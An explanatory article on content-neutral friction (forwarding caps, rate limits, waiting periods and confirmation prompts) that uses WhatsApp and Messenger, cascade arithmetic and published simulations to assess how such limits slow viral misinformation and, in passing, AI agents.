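# Content-neutral friction as a way to limit harm from viral content, AI agents and AI output

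## What content-neutral friction is

Content-neutral friction is a rule that makes an action slower, more expensive or less frequent, whatever its content. A messaging platform can contain a false rumour by finding and deleting it, but a person or program must first decide that it is false. The platform can instead limit how many chats any message, true or false, can be forwarded to at once. WhatsApp has set this limit at "only five chats at once" since January 2019, according to an update to its *More changes to forwarding* (2018). Before the company began limiting forwards in July 2018, a user could forward a message to as many as 256 people, MIT Technology Review reported. Users can still reach more than five chats by forwarding a message again, but this takes more work.

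Software designers have mostly used "friction" to mean a fault. *Fact and Friction* (Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami, 2023) describes how computer science students learn early to remove whatever slows a process down, and cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2011 promise of "frictionless experiences" on Facebook. Legal scholars and researchers who study platforms have since used the word for a remedy, and they define it broadly. *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* (Center for American Progress, 2020) defines friction as "anything that inhibits user action within a digital interface". *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) includes any design decision that demands more effort from users or reduces the reach of what they do. Both definitions include friction that depends on what a post says, which content-neutral friction excludes.

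### Four forms

- A rate limit sets a maximum number of actions in a given time. The dating site Coffee Meets Bagel, one of the examples in Garland and colleagues, lets a user make only a certain number of connection requests a day.
- A forwarding cap sets a maximum number of people or chats to which a user can pass on a message at once, as WhatsApp's does.
- A waiting period is a fixed delay between requesting an action and its taking effect. A social network could hold every post for ten minutes before publishing it, a measure of the kind that Frischmann and Benesch (2023) discuss in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*.
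- A confirmation step is an extra click, prompt or approval that an action requires before it takes effect. Twitter (now X) asked users who were about to share an article they had not opened whether they would like to open it first.

Some of these measures are stricter than others. Users can get past Twitter's prompt with one more click, but they cannot get past Coffee Meets Bagel's limit until the next day. Platforms can also adjust these measures, which Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues count as a main advantage over a ban. For example, a platform can set a cap at twenty chats or at one, tighten it before an election and loosen it afterwards.

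Some hurdles slow everyone down in order to stop certain people. Frischmann and Benesch credit the law professor Mark Lemley with distinguishing these checks from delays that let people go ahead once they have thought about it. A speed bump only slows drivers down, while a sobriety checkpoint stops everyone so that the police can take drunk drivers off the road. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a website sets to keep automated programs out, is closer to the checkpoint. It is content-neutral because it doesn't depend on what a visitor wants to say, but it does sort visitors, and it can wrongly shut out some, such as people with poor eyesight.

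### Friction and content judgment

Content judgment means deciding whether to allow a message, output or action based on what it says or does. A human moderator who removes a post is judging content, and so is a company that uses a classifier, a program that labels content or actions as harmful or harmless. Classifiers sometimes block a harmless item (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). A forwarding cap can't misclassify a message because it applies the same limit to rumours and birthday greetings.

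A neutral rule can treat messages differently, as long as the difference doesn't depend on their content. WhatsApp applies a tighter limit to messages that people have already forwarded many times, based only on a count of forwards. Twitter's prompt about unopened articles depended on whether the user had opened the article, regardless of what it said.

Many designs mix the two approaches. In another Twitter experiment, which Garland and colleagues describe, users saw a prompt to reconsider only when a program detected language in their reply that might offend. They could still send the reply, so the prompt was friction, but whether they saw it depended on the reply's content. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook added friction to joining political groups. Facebook did not have to judge what was true, but it still had to judge content to decide which groups were political.

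The term "circuit breaker" is especially confusing because it is used for both content-neutral and content-based ways of slowing posts that spread fast. The Center for American Progress used "virality circuit breaker" for a content-based proposal, in which platforms would suspend the algorithmic promotion of trending coronavirus posts that showed reliable markers of misinformation. Garland and colleagues use "circuit breaker" for a content-neutral brake on anything that reaches too many people too quickly. They model it on the stock exchange, which halts trading in every share when an index falls steeply enough.

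A mixed design inherits the weaknesses of whoever or whatever judges the content, though some matter less than others. A false positive does less harm than it would under a deletion rule, because the innocent user sees a needless prompt and carries on. A false negative does just as much harm, because a harmful post that the classifier misses meets no friction. Human judgment also adds delay. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* simulates sharing friction that begins only after professional fact-checkers have rated an article false or misleading, so it has to treat the time between the first share and the intervention as a variable. A cap that covers every message avoids this delay because it is already in force when the first person shares.

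### Two ways friction can work

Friction can make a person reconsider. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues explain this using the distinction that psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. An experienced driver steers almost without noticing, but on a snowy road at night the same driver turns the music off to concentrate. Designers of a prompt hope it will cause a similar change in someone about to share a post.

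Friction can also reduce speed and volume without changing anyone's mind. If users can forward a message to only five chats at a time instead of 256, it takes more forwards to spread as far, and some of those forwards will never happen. Garland and colleagues call friction "cognitive" if it acts on thought and "structural" if it acts on the flow of information. They add a "normative" kind, which appeals to community rules and so also depends on how people think. They interpret the evidence as showing that measures aimed at individuals are promising but achieve their intended results at scale less reliably than changes to the system itself.

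It can be hard to tell whether friction works by making people reconsider or by demanding effort. In 2016 Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, changed its form for reporting suspicious persons. The new form asked about behaviour first. If a user described someone's appearance, it asked for details of hair, build, clothing and shoes, and it rejected reports that gave only a race. According to Nextdoor, racial profiling fell by 75 percent, and the number of users who gave up partway rose by 50 percent. Some of those users may have reconsidered, and others may simply have tired of the form. Nextdoor never published the study, although Garland and colleagues confirmed it with former employees. The form is also another mixed case, because it responded to what people wrote.

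The reduction in speed and volume is the only effect of friction that is sure to carry over to machines. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues mention two cases that involve no human deliberation. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer have to solve a small cryptographic puzzle before an email could reach the recipient's inbox. The stock exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds to take away an unfair advantage from the fastest traders. That is too short a time for anyone to reflect, so if the delay works, it does so by changing what a fast program can gain.

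The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. An agent may or may not revise its plan when prompted to check it. A limit of ten messages an hour holds either way, provided the agent cannot bypass the program that enforces it.

The distinction has consequences for what friction can be expected to achieve, and a simulation by Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, makes them fairly precise. Their model contains simulated users who, each time they become active, either post something new or reshare an item from their feed, with equal probability. Two numbers control the experiment:

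- *f* is the probability that a user about to reshare meets a prompt and does not go through with it.
- *ℓ* is the probability that a user who has met a prompt before has learned from it, and now picks items to share by their quality instead of by how engaging they are.

Without learning (*ℓ* = 0), friction reduced the number of posts but did not change their average quality. With perfect learning and *f* at only 0.1, average quality rose by more than a third, to about 0.47. Raising *f* further brought no additional gain, and heavy friction was harmful because it prevented users from applying what they had learned.

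The result at *ℓ* = 0 is almost an assumption of the model. Jahn and colleagues drew each post's quality and appeal independently and applied friction at random, so friction alone could not favour good posts. They also built the learning into the model rather than observing it in people. Still, the model shows that a purely neutral limit can improve the mix only if the people under it change their choices or if harmful items depend on speed and volume more than harmless ones do. It is uncertain whether machines would change their choices, so for them any improvement depends mostly on the second condition.

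### Reasons for preferring friction, and the objection to it

One reason is encryption. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipients can read them. The company therefore cannot search its network for a rumour, but it can limit forwarding without knowing what anyone forwards.

Another reason to prefer content-neutral friction is distrust of whoever judges the content. A platform or government that rules on truth may favour its own side, and people will suspect even an honest one of doing so. Whoever sets a cap has much less room for partiality. In the United States, the First Amendment also restricts government content judgments far more severely than neutral rules. Programs that judge content make errors too, and people who expect those errors to be common, or expect adversaries to exploit them, have a reason to want some protection that does not depend on a classifier.

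Garland and colleagues argue more broadly against making efficiency the main aim of platform design. They say platforms earn money from advertising, which depends on attention, so companies design for speed and ease, which does some harm to deliberation and trust. They give examples of systems that work better when their parts are slowed. In schools of fish, a false alarm about a predator rarely spreads beyond a few individuals, while a real one can set off the entire school. This is apparently because each fish responds to only a few near neighbours, so an alarm dies out unless many fish detect the same threat. Neurons need a short recovery time before they can fire again, and this makes their signals more precise.

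These analogies show that less friction is not always better. They do not show that a particular limit on a particular platform does good, and the paper does not claim that they do. It reviews other people's work and proposes experiments but does not run them. It also warns that too much friction can make a platform unusable, that repeated banners annoy people, and that finding the level of friction that best balances a platform's competing aims is probably intractable.

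The usual objection is that friction also burdens harmless activity. Frischmann and Benesch quote the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who points out that a speed bump slows ambulances and fire engines as well as speeding cars. When WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limits, it acknowledged that not all forwarding is bad, pointing to the helpful information, funny videos and memes that people pass on. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, who favour friction, accept that more friction reduces the spread of valuable speech as well as false news.

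Friction may also burden the wrong people. The same researchers bypassed WhatsApp's limits with modest technical skill and found ready-made tools that do it for others. Organised propagandists have far more reason to look for such tools than someone sharing a recipe. The researchers respond that propagandists still rely on ordinary users to spread falsehoods further, and that the limits do restrict those users.

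Content-neutral friction is not necessarily benign. Frischmann and Benesch examine an iPhone design in which users could turn location tracking on with one touch, while turning it off took an extra step past a warning in red. The extra step had nothing to do with what anyone said, but it served the company's interest in leaving tracking on.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the harmful activity needs speed and volume more than the harmless activity around it does. If a rumour does its damage by reaching thousands of strangers in an afternoon, while family news reaches everyone it concerns in two or three chats, a cap on forwarding prevents much of the harm and barely affects harmless messages. If false news is so attractive that people will keep forwarding it five chats at a time, the cap may mostly slow everything else. Encryption, which makes the cap appealing in the first place,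 also makes it hard to find out which is true, because WhatsApp cannot see the content of the messages it has slowed.

### What "works" could mean

People who claim that friction works or fails often use different measures. The simplest measure is a drop in shares. WhatsApp was able to report that forwards fell after it capped them, because it can count forwards without knowing what the messages say.

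A more demanding measure is a better ratio of true to false in what still circulates. A limit can greatly reduce volume and still worsen this ratio, as in a case Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues imagine, where the sharing of false news falls by ten percent and that of cat videos by ninety. A limit can also improve the ratio without any regard to content. Garland and colleagues cite a model by Jackson, Malladi and McAdams in which caps did this by keeping chains of sharing short, because messages became distorted each time someone passed them on.

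Friction could also work by changing what people believe, but a change in what they share does not imply a change in belief. Someone who decides not to share a false headline after a prompt about accuracy may still believe it, and someone who never forwards anything may be convinced by a single copy they receive.

The last meaning is less harm, such as fewer people attacked because of a rumour, less money lost or less damage done by a program. Road engineers have evidence of this kind. A 2004 study by Tester and colleagues, which Garland and colleagues cite at the start of their paper, associated speed humps with 53 to 60 percent lower odds of injury or death among children struck by a car. A count of forwarded messages is more like a measurement of car speeds. The count may well be connected with harm, but someone has to show the connection, and for a messaging app that means tracing violence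 in a town back to messages the company cannot read.

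## How limits and delays change the spread of a message

Simple arithmetic shows when a forwarding cap can stop a message and when it can only slow it. A message spreads in a cascade, the tree of onward shares that starts from one sender. Suppose each sender forwards it to *n* chats, each chat has *g* readers, and each reader forwards it in turn with probability *q*. One sender then produces, on average, this many new senders:

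R = *n* × *g* × *q*

Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number. On average, the first sender produces R new senders, those produce R², and so on, so the average total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …. If R is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum is 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, the terms grow, and the cascade can keep growing until everyone has seen the message.

With ten readers in each chat, the results for a mild rumour (*q* = 0.01) and a gripping one (*q* = 0.05) are:

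| Chats per sender | R, mild rumour | Average senders | R, gripping rumour | Average senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | keeps growing | 10 | keeps growing |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | keeps growing |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A cap of five chats stops the mild rumour but only slows the gripping one. In chats of this size, the cap brings R below 1 for any message that fewer than 2 percent of readers forward. At twenty chats the threshold is 0.5 percent, so the cap of five makes the most difference to messages that 0.5 to 2 percent of readers forward. If readers decide independently, about one in ten gripping rumours will die out by chance under the cap of five, even though R is 2.5.

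The formula assumes that every sender uses the full allowance and then stops, but many people forward to fewer chats than the cap allows, and determined ones forward a second batch. It also assumes that every reader is new. Members of one group often belong to others, and this overlap lowers the real R as a message spreads.

### How the arithmetic fits real cascades

In *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011), Iribarren and Moro tested a version of this arithmetic on marketing campaigns in eleven European countries. People could recommend a company's newsletter to friends by email for a chance to win a laptop, and the server recorded who recommended it to whom. The campaigns reached 31,183 people. About 8.4 percent of those who received a recommendation made their own, to 2.96 people on average, so R was about 0.25. The people who started the cascades contacted an average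 of 2.51 people. From these figures, Iribarren and Moro calculated that the average cascade should reach 4.4 people, including its starter. The actual average was 4.34.

The match between the calculated and observed average cascade size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forwarding rates used in the calculation came from the same cascades, so the two figures had to agree closely. The distribution of cascade sizes was a harder test. A model in which people varied greatly in how many recommendations they made reproduced it well, including rare large cascades such as one of 122 people in Spain. If the number of recommendations had varied only modestly around the average, a cascade that large would have occurred about once in every trillion cascades started.

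About 2 percent of the people who made recommendations made more than ten. A cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it, and the average participant, who made 2.6 recommendations, would not have reached a limit of five. The effect of a cap on R therefore depends on how much of the forwarding comes from a few heavy users. The campaigns also suggest that *n* and *q* rise together. In countries where a larger share of recipients passed the offer on, each of them contacted more people on average (a correlation of 0.92). If rumours behave in the same way, more people will forward a gripping rumour and each will forward it more times, but a cap limits only the number of forwards per person.

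A forwarding cap can also change the balance between true and false messages. Juul and colleagues (2021), quoted in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022), found that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differed mainly in how infectious they were. Suppose 1 percent of readers forward a true story and 1.8 percent forward a false one. Under a cap of twenty chats, both stories would keep growing. Under a cap of five, R is 0.5 for the true story and 0.9 for the false one, so both die out, the true story after an average of two senders and the false one after ten. The false story still gets five times as many senders. A cap of four would reduce the averages to 1.7 and 3.6. The false story's average falls more because small changes in R have a larger effect when R is close to 1.

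In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) found the same compounding in a simulation. They fitted a model to about 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of activity around false or misleading claims about the 2020 US election. In the simulation, making users 10 percent less likely to share cut total posts by 26 percent. A 20 percent reduction in sharing cut posts by 40 percent, and a 40 percent reduction cut them by 56 percent. The model reproduced the overall volume of posts, but nobody has tested the predicted reductions on Twitter.

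Compounding helps much less when most people see a story from its first poster. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* simulated friction that made users 75 percent less likely to retweet 37 articles that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Even when applied with no delay, this friction reduced exposure among people likely to believe the articles by at most 16.5 percent on average. Accounts with large followings had often posted the articles themselves, and friction on retweets did not affect those original posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues got much more favourable results, partly because their simulation shrank the audience of every account that posted and counted posts instead of susceptible readers.

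Algorithmic feeds complicate the calculation further because they largely determine who sees a post. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, point out that the model by Bak-Coleman and colleagues includes neither the network of users nor the platform's selection of content. Their own model, fitted to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, separates what users see from how they respond. In their simulations, accuracy prompts, which change responses, slightly reduced retweeting but left audiences as segregated as before. A chronological feed, which changes exposure, reduced both. Changing exposure (*n* × *g*) and changing responses (*q*) can therefore have different effects even when both reduce sharing.

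### What a delay changes

A waiting period lengthens the time between shares but does not change R, so it slows a message without reducing its final audience. Suppose R is 2 and each round of forwarding takes an hour. After ten hours, the tenth round has about a thousand new senders. If the platform adds an hour to every forward, the message reaches only its fifth round in that time, with 32 new senders, and it reaches the tenth round after twenty hours.

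Iribarren and Moro derive this result mathematically. In their equations, the size of a cascade at a given moment depends partly on how long people take to respond, but its final size depends only on the numbers of recommendations. People who responded slowly in the campaigns also made about as many recommendations as people who responded quickly (the correlation was −0.05). However, those people chose when to respond. A compulsory wait could make some users give up, which would reduce *q* as well as speed.

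A delay can also reduce a cascade's final size if interest fades in the meantime. Suppose R starts at 2 and halves every twelve hours as people lose interest. If each round takes one hour, the cascade grows for about twelve rounds before R falls below 1, and it ends with about 950 senders on average. If each round takes six hours, it grows for only two rounds and ends with about twelve senders on average.

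The election data give some support to the idea that interest fades. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that most claims grew rapidly for only hours or days, and in their model a topic's virality decays over time. They suggest that this may happen because people move on to newer topics or because most interested people have already seen the claim. A delay shrinks a rumour's audience in the first case, since more people lose interest the longer it is held back, but in the second it only postpones the point at which most interested people have seen it.

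A delay can also give someone time to intervene. In simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, stopping all posts about a false claim after 30 minutes reduced the total by 94 percent, while stopping them after four hours reduced it by 56 percent. These figures assume that the platform catches every claim, and the benefit falls sharply if it acts on only one in five. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* found that the average false article reached half of its eventual susceptible audience within three hours. Making posts that linked to the article 75 percent less visible cut exposure among susceptible users by 60 percent or more if the platform acted within an hour, and by 25 percent or less if it took over ten hours.

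A neutral delay could therefore help a platform that has fact-checkers ready to use the extra time. But the benefit then depends on judging content, which friction was supposed to make less necessary. The delay also slows any correction that users pass on through the same channel.

### Why shorter chains can carry truer messages

A cap could improve accuracy as well as reduce volume if people distort messages when they pass them on. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022), in *Learning through the grapevine*, describe a tweet inviting people to a "street style shooting" in London's Oxford Circus, which meant the filming of a commercial. Within minutes other users had turned it into a warning about gunfire.

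In their model the truth about some question is either 1 or 0, and people pass on messages that state one or the other. At each relay, a 0 turns into a 1 with probability μ01, and a 1 turns into a 0 with probability μ10. These changes can be accidental or deliberate. The quantity M = 1 − μ01 − μ10 measures how much of the original information survives each relay. If the truth is 1, the ratio of true to false messages after T relays is:

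(μ01 + μ10 × M^T) / (μ10 − μ10 × M^T)

With μ01 = 0.05 and μ10 = 0.15, M is 0.8 and the ratio falls as follows:

| Relays | True messages for each false one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.49 |

After many relays the ratio approaches μ01/μ10, or one third, and a reader can learn almost nothing about the truth from the messages. Most are 0s because people turn 1s into 0s more often than the reverse. If the two probabilities were equal, true messages would still outnumber false ones after any number of relays, though by a shrinking margin. The case for a cap in this model therefore depends on distortion that favours one side, which might happen when people with strong political views pass on the version they prefer.

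Whether limits help also depends on what readers know. A reader who knew the exact distortion rates and how far each message had travelled could correct for both, and would benefit from every additional message. Jackson and colleagues assume instead that readers cannot tell how far a message has travelled and believe whichever version they hear more often.

A platform can then limit depth, the number of times people relay a message in a chain, or breadth, the number of recipients each sender reaches. Jackson and colleagues prefer a limit on depth because it removes the least reliable messages and keeps all the others. When μ01 is the smaller probability, the point at which false messages overtake true ones is:

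T* = log(½ × (1 − μ01/μ10)) / log M

This gives 4.9 relays in the example above, so a platform could allow four and block the fifth. Every message that still arrived would be more likely true than false, and the platform would not need to restrict breadth as well for the sake of accuracy. A breadth cap is cruder because it removes messages that have been relayed only a few times along with those relayed many times. It improves accuracy only because, when each sender reaches many people, long chains multiply faster than short ones.

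Jackson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tree in which each person hears from three others and a true message turns false with probability 0.15 at each step, never the reverse. Without a cap, the person at the end of the chains receives 58 correct and 63 incorrect messages. Blocking the most distant sources leaves 22 correct and 18 incorrect. Limiting each person to two contacts leaves 19 correct and 12 incorrect in their drawing, a better ratio still, but that result depends on which branches the drawing removes. With this limit, the model's probabilities give an average of about 16 correct and 15 incorrect messages.

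Both caps also withhold many correct messages, as McAdams acknowledges in Duke Today's *Economists Have a Method for Reducing Fake News on Social Media*.

The practical argument for breadth caps is that a platform may be unable to follow a message from person to person, especially if users retype or edit it. WhatsApp's tighter limit on messages that have already been forwarded many times suggests that an encrypted service can sometimes follow forwards without reading them. Where a platform cannot follow forwards, its breadth cap has to bring R below 1. In the model, R is the average number of people each sender reaches multiplied by the probability that a recipient passes the message on. With the distortion rates in the table, true messages outnumber false ones overall only if R is below 0.875. A cap that leaves a gripping rumour with an R of 2.5 would therefore fail to contain it and would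 also let false messages outnumber true ones.

A platform might also choose a looser cap than its users need. In one of the paper's examples, true messages outnumber false ones on average as long as each person hears from fewer than 4.6 others, but the margin is largest when each person hears from 1.83. A company that earns money from traffic has a reason to prefer the higher figure.

### When messages stay intact

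The evidence for distortion comes mainly from text that people copied by hand. Jackson and colleagues cite a post about health care that Facebook users copied hundreds of thousands of times, with a mutation rate of about 11 percent. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) measured that rate in data from 2009 to 2011, when Facebook had no button for sharing exact copies of such posts, so users copied and pasted them. It counted any edit as a mutation, including adding "thinks that" at the start or changing "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours". Because the 11 percent includes edits like these, which don't make a true claim false, it is not an estimate of μ01 or μ10.

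Adamic and colleagues left photographs and videos out of their study partly because people cannot modify them as easily as text. Forwarding copies an image exactly. If a fifth of the images are false at the start and people forward true and false ones equally often, a fifth will still be false after any number of relays. A cap then reduces true and false images in the same proportion, so it does not produce the accuracy benefit that Jackson and colleagues describe. It may still produce some of that benefit if people add misleading captions as they forward images.

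Distortion can also make a message more contagious, which the model by Jackson and colleagues leaves out. In *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks*, Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) model information that can change into a variant with a different chance of spreading, as when someone exaggerates a story hoping it will go viral. They found that standard models without such changes could predict the final size of an outbreak well but were often wrong about how likely one was to start. A forwarding cap that lowers R to 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee that a message will die out. A mild rumour may survive for a few relays, and if someone turns it into a version that five times as many readers forward, R rises to 2.5 under the same cap. Shorter chains leave fewer opportunities for someone to change the message in this way.

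In simulations by Jahn and colleagues, friction improved the average quality of posts only when users also learned to recognise quality. The model had 1,000 accounts, each with a feed of fifteen posts, and the content of posts never changed. Because half of all actions were reshares, the setting that raised average quality most prevented only 5 percent of actions. Average quality improved noticeably even when users applied what they had learned only one time in ten.

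Jahn and colleagues also measured whether better posts became more popular, using a rank correlation that is 0 when quality and popularity are unrelated and 1 when their rankings match perfectly. The correlation stayed near 0 without learning and reached only 0.139 at best. Engaging posts of poor quality did well even under the most favourable settings.

To teach users, they propose short quizzes on a platform's community standards, which would appear at random when users are about to share or like something. The prompts would be content-neutral, although the lesson would be about content. In the published version of the work, *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025) call the simulations preliminary and propose a field experiment. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), that experiment was still the next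 step in November 2025, and the researchers planned to use a simulated platform if no major social network would work with them.

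## Forwarding caps on WhatsApp and Messenger

WhatsApp introduced its first forwarding cap after a series of mob killings of innocent people in India, where false rumours about child kidnappers had spread on the app. Poynter (2018) reported in July that roughly a dozen people had been killed since May. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) cites a count of more than two dozen deaths since April 2018.

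On July 19, 2018, WhatsApp began a test that limited users to 20 chats per forward in most countries and to five in India. It also removed the quick forward button beside media in India. India was its biggest market, with 200 million of its 1.5 billion users, Fortune (2018) reported. WhatsApp said people there forwarded more messages, photos and videos than people in any other country.

Accounts of the earlier limit differ. MIT Technology Review reported it as 256 people, but according to Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, users could previously forward a message to everyone in their address book. Some Brazilian politicians promised to fight to raise the new cap from 20 to 200.

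On January 21, 2019, six months after introducing a five-chat forwarding limit in India, WhatsApp extended it to all countries. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it limited "highly forwarded" messages to one chat at a time. Two years later WABetaInfo, a website that tracks changes to the app, reported that WhatsApp was gradually introducing a limit of one group at a time for messages that had already been forwarded.

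Because users can forward the same message again, each cap really sets the number of times they must repeat the action:

| Limit | Chats per forward | Forwards needed to reach 256 chats |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 (MIT Technology Review's figure) | 256 | 1 |
| July 2018, outside India | 20 | 13 |
| January 2019, worldwide | 5 | 52 |
| April 2020, highly forwarded messages | 1 | 256 |

On September 3, 2020, Facebook's Messenger capped forwarding at five people or groups. In the announcement, *Introducing a Forwarding Limit on Messenger*, Sullivan (2020) called such limits an effective way to slow viral misinformation, and mentioned the pandemic and coming elections in the United States and New Zealand. The cap did not reach the Philippines until December, according to Vernise Tantuco of the news site Rappler.

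Messenger loosened the cap on July 2, 2025. The company said users wanted to share with more people at once, especially around holidays. It kept the limit of five for certain accounts, such as those that had behaved in suspicious or "scammy" ways. The limit had applied to everyone, but it now depends on the company's judgment of the sender. The company published no figures on what the cap had achieved or what harm loosening it might do.

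### Counting forwards without reading messages

WhatsApp can apply the one-chat limit to encrypted messages because each message carries its own count. WABetaInfo describes a hidden counter that goes up each time someone forwards the message. The counter does not record who wrote or forwarded the message. When it reaches the threshold, the app shows a double arrow and lets users forward the message to only one chat at a time. WABetaInfo puts the threshold at five forwards, while MacRumors (2020) reported that the limit applies after more than five.

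The counter measures the length of a forwarding chain, not a message's popularity. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) explains that the label "forwarded many times" means a message has passed through at least five separate users since the original sender. If ten thousand people each forward an original message once, every copy has a count of one. The 2020 rule therefore resembles the depth limit that Jackson and colleagues recommend, but it narrows a long chain instead of ending it.

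Suppose one reader in every chat forwards a message to five new chats. After five steps the message is in 3,905 chats, 3,125 of them reached in the last step. If the one-chat limit then takes effect, each further step adds another 3,125 chats instead of five times as many as the step before. The message stops spreading only if, on average, fewer than one reader per chat forwards it. Under the cap of 20, the fifth step alone would have reached 3.2 million chats. Much of the one-chat limit's value depends on the cap of five, which keeps the number of chats small until the limit takes effect.

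### What WhatsApp's figures count

WhatsApp reported in April 2020 that total forwards worldwide had fallen 25 percent after its earlier limits. That figure covers all forwards, harmful and harmless messages alike. The company did not say whether the drop followed the cap of 20 or the cap of five, or whether it lasted.

Later that month a spokesperson said the number of highly forwarded messages sent worldwide had fallen by 70 percent (9to5Google, 2020). This second figure covers about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020).

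The second figure is larger but applies to far fewer messages. Garimella and Chauchard's *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) analyses messages that users in India and Brazil donated for research. Only about 1 percent of the content had been forwarded often enough to get the label. In the Indian data that Liu and colleagues collected in 2023 and 2024, labelled messages made up about 1.5 percent of all messages and 6 percent of forwards. The share may have been higher before the cap.

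Neither figure comes from an experiment with a comparison group. WhatsApp had seen a significant increase in forwarding in the weeks before it introduced the one-chat limit, so some of the 70 percent drop may have been a return to normal. The limit can also reduce forwarding sharply without making anyone reconsider whether to share a message. A user who would have forwarded a message to four chats but now forwards it to one sends 75 percent fewer copies. If another user saves a photo and sends it as a new message, the count of forwards falls while the photo continues to circulate.

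WhatsApp's figures also don't show how much of the traffic stopped by the cap was false. Garimella and colleagues examined donated messages that carried the label and found that misinformation made up 26 percent of them in India, 30.5 percent in Indonesia and 10.5 percent in Colombia. If the messages that the cap stopped were similar, most of them were not misinformation. But the samples were small and unusual: 31 Hindu men from one Indian village, 74 Indonesian students, and 75 Colombians from a list of people interested in taking part in research. The donated messages had also circulated while the cap was in place, and the ones it stopped may have been different.

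### A simulation of the cap of five

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) tested the cap of five in a simulation based on real WhatsApp groups. The researchers joined public political groups, which anyone with an invitation link can enter, and saved what members posted from 60 days before an election to 15 days after it. They tracked images because people usually forward them unchanged, so software can recognise the copies.

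| Country | Groups | Users | Unique images | Groups in the largest connected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (2018) | 414 | 17,465 | 258,000 | 65% |
| India (2019) | 5,839 | 362,739 | 509,000 | 93% |
| Indonesia (2019) | 217 | 8,388 | 16,000 | 55% |

Melo and colleagues treated two groups as connected if they shared a member. In each country's largest network, the average distance between two groups was only about three steps.

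They then simulated a rumour with a model from epidemiology. Users are "susceptible" until the rumour appears in one of their groups, "exposed" once it does, and "infected" once they share it. The rumour starts with one randomly chosen user, and two probabilities control how readily people become infected and share. The forwarding limit sets how many groups an infected user can send the rumour to. The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256.

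With both probabilities at 0.1, the rumour could reach the whole network in about 60 rounds whatever the limit. When they varied how viral the rumour was, lower limits slowed it considerably. Their results section reports a slowdown of one order of magnitude, while their conclusion reports up to two for a limit of five compared with the original 256. They concluded that the limits delay messages but cannot keep highly viral ones from spreading through the network quickly.

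The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. In the basic model, users never lose interest, so even a barely viral rumour eventually infects everyone, and no cap above zero could stop it. In the simple arithmetic for R, by contrast, each person shares once and a cap can end a cascade. Real users probably fall between these two assumptions.

A later version of the simulation is more informative because rumours expire after a set number of rounds. Under the cap of five, a rumour that lasted 100 rounds still exposed more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 usually infected almost all of them. Melo and colleagues did not report the same test for limits of 20 and 256, so the results show that large outbreaks could still happen under the cap, but not how many it prevented.

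The researchers also measured spread in minutes instead of rounds, using the timing of real posts. In India, a rumour under the cap of five could expose 60 percent of users within 200 minutes. In Brazil, it took about two days to infect half of users, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80 percent. Automated accounts may partly explain the speed in India, since the researchers found more spam-like posting there.

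A delay can still matter because most images circulate only briefly. Among images shared at least twice, about 80 percent disappeared from the groups within two days. If an image would otherwise spread across a network in five hours, a tenfold slowdown stretches that to about two days, by which time most images have stopped circulating. However, a slowed image may also keep circulating for longer, and some images were still appearing after two months.

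These results cover only public political groups, and Melo and colleagues published them before the one-chat limit existed. They suggested adding a quarantine that would temporarily restrict forwarding for suspect users and content, especially during elections, but someone would have to decide who and what was suspect.

### Ways around the caps

Repeated forwarding costs a person who wants to reach twenty chats a little time, but it costs a program almost nothing.

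A user can also save a photo and send it as a new message. Forwards are counted per message rather than per picture, so the new copy starts from zero and others can again send it to five chats at once. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get round the restrictions. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times, 59 percent did not carry the flag. Some of these may not result from evasion, since a copy that has passed through only two people has a low count even if the same picture has spread widely.

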